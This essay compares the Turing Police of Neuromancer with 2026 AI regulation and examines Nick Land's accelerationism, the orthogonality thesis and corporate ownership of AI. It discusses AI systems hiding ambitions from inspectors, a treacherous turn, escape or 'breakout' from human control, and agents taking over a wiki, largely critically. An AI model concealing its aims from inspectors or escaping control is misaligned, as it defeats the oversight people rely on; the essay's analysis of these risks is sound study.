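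Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence would take in the whole state of the world, and that nobody could restrict it that tightly and still use it to fight epidemics or poverty. This seems right about formal proof, since nobody can yet read a large model's weights and prove how the model will behave. But the objection is practical and doesn't depend on Turing's theorem.

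So regulators have to work from indirect evidence, as the Turing agents did with the clinic's patents and the missing cassette. In June 2026 the evidence was the Amazon report, which may have been weak. Anthropic says that when it repeated the work, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. For one of these, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit it, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though outsiders with access to the same models could check it. If Anthropic is right, the government restricted Fable 5 for something that weaker models could already do.

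Self-improvement would be even harder to catch this way. People at AI companies already have models write much of their code, and there may never be a clear moment when an AI starts improving itself.

### Wiping a model

Ranger's point about foreheads is only half right. Fable 5 ran on many machines, but one company, Anthropic, controlled all of them and cut off every user in the world on one government's order. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI. The shutdown did not destroy the model, and Anthropic restored access less than three weeks later. The AI Act gives the Commission a comparable power to require a developer to withdraw or recall a model from the European market.

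None of this works on a model whose weights are public. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, is from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes weights. Once weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and no order will recover every copy.

The hardware is easier to control, as Yegge says. The United States requires licences for exporting its most advanced AI chips to China, although Chinese companies have got round this partly by renting chips in data centres abroad. Such controls can limit who trains the next model and how many copies of an existing one can run at once. They can't erase a model, and the American rules restrict buyers by country, not by what their AI does. A government that controlled the chips could perhaps have stopped Wintermute while it depended on a mainframe in Berne, but would have had much less chance once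 the merged mind had spread through the whole matrix.

### Inspectors without guns

The agencies that inspect AI models today work more like laboratories than police forces. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some leading models before release, by agreement with the companies that make them. The American centre tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide technical staff to work with the testers.

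Such testers may well see more than the Turing agents, who had to reconstruct Wintermute's plan from the outside. But the testers can't shut anything down themselves, and they depend on the companies for access. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, though, which got a model switched off in June.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 takes the same voluntary approach. It invites developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request that month, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite optimal. After the controls, a company might reasonably wonder what would happen if it declined such a request. Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

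### Making AI smarter as a crime

All these measures are based on the assumption that AI will keep getting more capable. The executive order is called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and the companies at the G7 lunch compete to build the cleverest model. In the novel, making an AI smarter is the crime that brings the agents to Case's hotel room, whereas in 2026 people did it for a salary.

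Some people want a law like Gibson's. In a 2000 essay, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI were uniquely dangerous because their products might copy themselves, and that the world should give up research on them. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, recalls that the essay started an argument among futurists over whether anyone could give up a technology like this, and whether there were better ways to reduce the risks. Most of those who expected machines to overtake people thought bans were unlikely to prevent it.

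The idea has since found more support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement under which governments would track AI chips, limit the size of training runs and outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence.

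This last provision is very nearly the law that Ranger thought no country would pass. It differs from Gibson's mainly in whom it targets, because it would stop people from building the machine, while the Turing Police wait for an existing machine to act. This makes it easier to define when the law applies, since inspectors can count chips and measure training runs without judging how intelligent a machine is. But the law would also cover much more, including research by people who have no wish to build a superintelligence.

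The draft depends on a coalition led by the United States and China. In June 2026, American AI companies were asking the US government to lead one international body, while China's foreign minister was calling for a different one.

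## Readers who side with the machine or look to its owners

The English philosopher Nick Land wanted the Turing Police to fail, whereas writers who compare them with regulators mostly assume that people should want them to succeed. RealClearBooks' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes a talk called "Meltdown" that Land, who taught at the University of Warwick, gave to academics, artists, hackers and DJs in the spring of 1994.

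The published text reads more like a prose poem than a philosophy paper, and it takes much of its vocabulary from Gibson. Kuang, the Chinese virus that Case steers through the AI's defences, is one of its names for a worldwide infection. "Wintermutation" is one of its labels for a revolt against every kind of central control. In one passage the reader is a fugitive who has just shot three Turing cops, the same number Wintermute kills in the novel.

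### Why policing might breed cunning

In *Meltdown*, Land describes AI emerging as a slave that people regard as property, "with the Turing cops already waiting", so it has to be "cunning from the start". He doesn't explain the reasoning, but an example can supply it. Suppose ten out of a hundred AIs want to exceed their limits, and two of those ten hide it well. The police find the other eight and wipe them. The share of ambitious AIs falls from 10 in 100 to 2 in 92, but both that remain can fool an inspector. If developers keep adjusting new systems until the inspector finds nothing wrong, they may also be teaching some of them to hide.

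So Land is probably right about the survivors. But people would not necessarily be safer with no police, since eight of the ten ambitious machines are gone. The novel also supports him only in part, because fear of the Turing Police explains why Wintermute works in secret but not why it wants to merge.

Land also writes that the police must treat the emergence of a mind on the network as the "ultimate nuclear accident". Engineers can design a reactor so that its core is unlikely to melt, but they have few good options once it starts melting. He expects prevention to fail as well, because markets are becoming able to manufacture intelligence faster than governments can control them. He calls everything that keeps people in charge, from states to families to habits of thought, the Human Security System. He thinks it is both oppressive and doomed: "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."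 The comparison with reactors is less hopeless than he makes it sound, because hundreds have run for decades and only a handful have melted down.

This is an early statement of what people now call accelerationism, which in Land's version is the view that technology and capital are escaping human control and nobody should hold them back. He quotes the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or push it further and "accelerate the process".

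Land dates the thresholds on the way to meltdown as 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, followed by an ellipsis. Each gap is half the one before, from 256 years down to one, so if the pattern continues the thresholds converge on 2012. The dates may have been part of the performance. As a forecast they failed despite fitting a neat curve, which may be a reason to be wary of other smooth curves of accelerating progress.

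### Anthropol

Twenty years later Land imagined his own version of the Turing Police. In 2015 he taught a course at the New Centre for Research & Practice about "Anthropol", an imaginary global agency that protects humanity from AI. Book Summaries' *Anthropol* has notes on the course's eight sessions. Land gave a talk on the same idea in New York in July 2016, and e-flux's *Live blog* (2016) published his abstract.

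In the abstract of the talk, Land complains that people who want to make AI friendly have never said clearly whether they are protecting a biological species or humanity as something that makes its own history. Either way, he thinks any defence will need a way of checking who is human. This gives Turing's test a new use, as a kind of passport control. The e-flux report of the talk includes the familiar website demand "Prove you're not a robot."

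Anthropol's practical difficulties are worse. A sufficiently intelligent enemy controls how it appears, so a harmless appearance is weak evidence that it is harmless. If an intelligence explosion is fast, it will be too late to respond by the time anyone can see it. The agency therefore has to act beforehand, and, as Land put it in New York, "Only a nonevent counts as a win." It could never show that it had been needed. It would also have to work in every country at once. According to Book Summaries, Land argued that the scheme would fail if American safety rules slowed development even slightly while Chinese competitors ignored them.

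Safety researchers will recognise most of this. Bostrom's treacherous turn, which Land discussed in the lectures, starts from the same worry. Land differs from Bostrom mainly over whose side to take. The argument about competition has held up well, as the rival American and Chinese proposals of June 2026 suggest. The argument about appearances depends on speed. If dangerous behaviour comes first in clumsy forms, people can learn from it, and the agents that took over a German wiki in 2026 were clumsy enough to be found out. Land could reply that people only catch the clumsy agents. He may be right, but then neither repeated incidents nor a complete absence of them could count against him.

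### Whether a clever machine could want paperclips

Land's sympathy for the machine also rests on a claim about what it would want. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The standard example is a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips and takes apart the planet, including its people, for material. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a machine becoming good, or even interesting, just because it is intelligent.

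Land thinks such a machine is close to impossible. In blog posts during the 2010s, he argued that the things Omohundro expected any capable AI to seek, such as resources, survival and greater intelligence, are the only real ends. In his view, every final goal in nature began as a useful means that grew out of proportion.

According to Book Summaries, Land also argued in the lectures that the orthogonality thesis contradicts the intelligence explosion its supporters fear. Making paperclips doesn't make a machine more intelligent, he argued, so a machine that reaches superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself must have been aiming at improvement all along and could not also have been aiming at paperclips.

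Land calls this drive the will to think, and defends it by changing one of Yudkowsky's thought experiments. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into a willing murderer, and he refuses it because he can foresee the deaths that would follow. Land's pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but may alter his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Refusing it means trusting something other than intelligence to decide what is right. Land thinks this position undermines itself, and that people who hold it will eventually lose to people who don't.

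Readers on LessWrong answered these arguments in 2024 and 2025. Their reply to the first, which seems decisive, is that the orthogonality thesis already allows that machines with different final goals will seek the same means. Even if every machine seeks resources, one could still have making paperclips as its final goal. Much the same point answers the argument from the explosion, because a paperclip maker would improve itself to make more paperclips. Gandhi has more than two choices, since he could look for a pill less likely to change his values, or first work out what it would mean to keep them.

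Land is partly right, because people who think hard about their values often change them. Their initial values may also not answer questions they have never considered, such as what to do with a distant galaxy. One reader therefore rejected both the view that goals and intelligence are fully independent and the view that intelligence fully determines goals. This reader argued that having consistent preferences takes intelligence, but that even a very intelligent mind would have some freedom in what it wanted. They also expected an AI that wanted to make paperclips and an AI that cared about people to behave alike for perhaps a million years, both gathering energy and building computers, before using these resources for different purposes.

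One of Land's defenders pointed out that curiosity grows with intelligence from the thermostat through the mosquito, the rat and the chimpanzee to human beings. But evolution produced all of these except the thermostat, so the pattern is weak evidence about minds that people build.

The philosopher Reza Negarestani, who spoke at the same New York event in 2016, objects to Land's whole way of arguing. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he writes of a position that "immunizes itself against reasons". The will to think is open to this charge because Land holds that nobody can consider whether to accept it without having already accepted it, which turns every objection into a form of agreement.

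Gibson's plot is awkward for Land here as well. Wintermute wants to become something greater, as Land's kind of machine would, but its designer apparently gave it that want. The AI Neuromancer, presumably about as clever, wants the opposite. Two comparable minds with opposed goals are what one would expect from the orthogonality thesis, though a novelist can give characters whatever goals the story needs.

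### Stories that make themselves real

At Warwick, Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, a group of graduate students, artists and philosophers. Its members used the word hyperstition for fiction that "makes itself real". *Hyperstition Myth Science Cyclops* describes how this is supposed to work. Many narrators tell the story, until nobody can say whose it is, and the people who spread it don't have to believe it.

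The idea is plainly true in a modest form, since many engineers read Gibson and got a picture of cyberspace from him before much of it existed. In *Meltdown*, Land goes further and writes of an "invasion from the future", as if the coming machine were arranging its own past. There is no evidence for this stronger claim, and the modest one doesn't depend on it.

Fiction can now influence AI more directly, because language models learn from text, including stories about AI. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well helped to improve their conduct. So fiction about AI can affect how an AI behaves. But the researchers chose those stories and trained the models on them deliberately. Their result doesn't show that *Neuromancer*, one book among an enormous number of texts, has made any model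 more inclined to scheme. It also doesn't show that stories about bad AIs do as much harm as stories about good ones do good. If anything, it counts against Land's fatalism, since people can decide which stories to use.

### Land's new admirers

For years Land had a small following. D'Ancona writes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* that Land's vision of AI seemed like raving until tech billionaires and far-right thinkers took it up. Some of them are drawn to him partly by his politics. He is a leading writer of the Dark Enlightenment, a movement hostile to democracy, some of whose members want states run like companies.

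Spike's *Nick Land November* places Land's return to the spotlight in the San Francisco Bay Area. At a house party there, the writer, Adina Glickstein, met an AI safety researcher who gave a thirty percent chance that a superintelligence would arrive in their lifetime and dominate or kill everyone. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a reprint of the profile that describes the 1994 talk, follows Land on his first visit to San Francisco since the mid-nineties. Land was delighted, and at the hedge fund Numerai he particularly liked the chief data officer, who was working hard to replace himself with AI. Land saw in all this the final "breakout" of nonhuman intelligence from democratic control.

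The articles show that Land is fashionable, but not that he has changed a decision at any AI company. The act he admired at Numerai, an employee automating his own job, presumably had the employer's approval, so it is an odd example of a breakout. In 1994 Land described the machine as a slave in revolt against the people who regarded it as property, but his admirers now include some of the people who own the machines.

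### The owners

HackerNoon's *Who the AI Works For* treats ownership as the point of the novel and argues that Gibson's best insight was that power "would still have owners" after AI arrived. The Tessier-Ashpools of the present are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. In its 2025 financial year Microsoft expected to spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI, and Alphabet raised its planned capital spending for 2025 to about $85 billion. In October 2026 Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* put that year's plans much higher, at about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $205 billion for Alphabet.

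HackerNoon argues that spending on this scale changes every later decision. Idle data centres lose money, so caution starts to look like waste, and sincere, safety-minded executives end up moving nearly as fast as careless ones would. Users rarely notice because they talk to a friendly assistant and never see the company's finances. This is a better argument than calling the owners villains. But the claim that the companies have "no real reverse gear" goes too far, since Anthropic switched off its best models in June 2026, though only after a government order.

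Tessier-Ashpool is an odd choice to stand for the hyperscalers. HackerNoon opens with Gibson's line that power in Case's world means corporate power. In the novel, that line introduces the zaibatsus, multinationals that survive the assassination of their executives because others are waiting to replace them. Gibson then says that Tessier-Ashpool is different, "an atavism, a clan". Microsoft and Alphabet, with their public shareholders and replaceable managers, are much more like the zaibatsus.

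Land also noticed the zaibatsus, and he makes a stronger claim about corporations than HackerNoon does. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) said that the single question of whether capitalism and AI have the same goal had guided his work for twenty years. The following year, according to Book Summaries, he suggested that companies such as Google and Facebook might already be primitive artificial intelligences, with people as their replaceable cells. If he is right, asking who owns the AI explains little, because the owners serve a larger system too. But his view makes it easy to forget that a company's directors can still sell a data centre or cancel a model, and that laws can make them do it.

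The novel partly supports the ownership reading. The Turing Police never question a family's right to own an AI, provided it stays within its limits, and they arrest Case, a hired hacker, rather than an owner. Yet 3Jane, one of the owners, is afraid of them, so the law evidently applies to owners too.

The ownership reading leaves out the fact that the Tessier-Ashpools lose. Their own companies supply the virus that sets Wintermute free, and the family spends too much of its time frozen to supervise anything. HackerNoon concedes that Wintermute "found a way to exceed its constraints", but concludes that AI works for whoever controls the infrastructure. In the book, that is true only until the last night, when a member of the family says the password.

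The two dangers need different remedies. Taking the AIs away from the Tessier-Ashpools would not have removed Wintermute's compulsion to merge. Even if the Turing Police had done their job perfectly, one family would still have been free to use two very capable minds however it liked.
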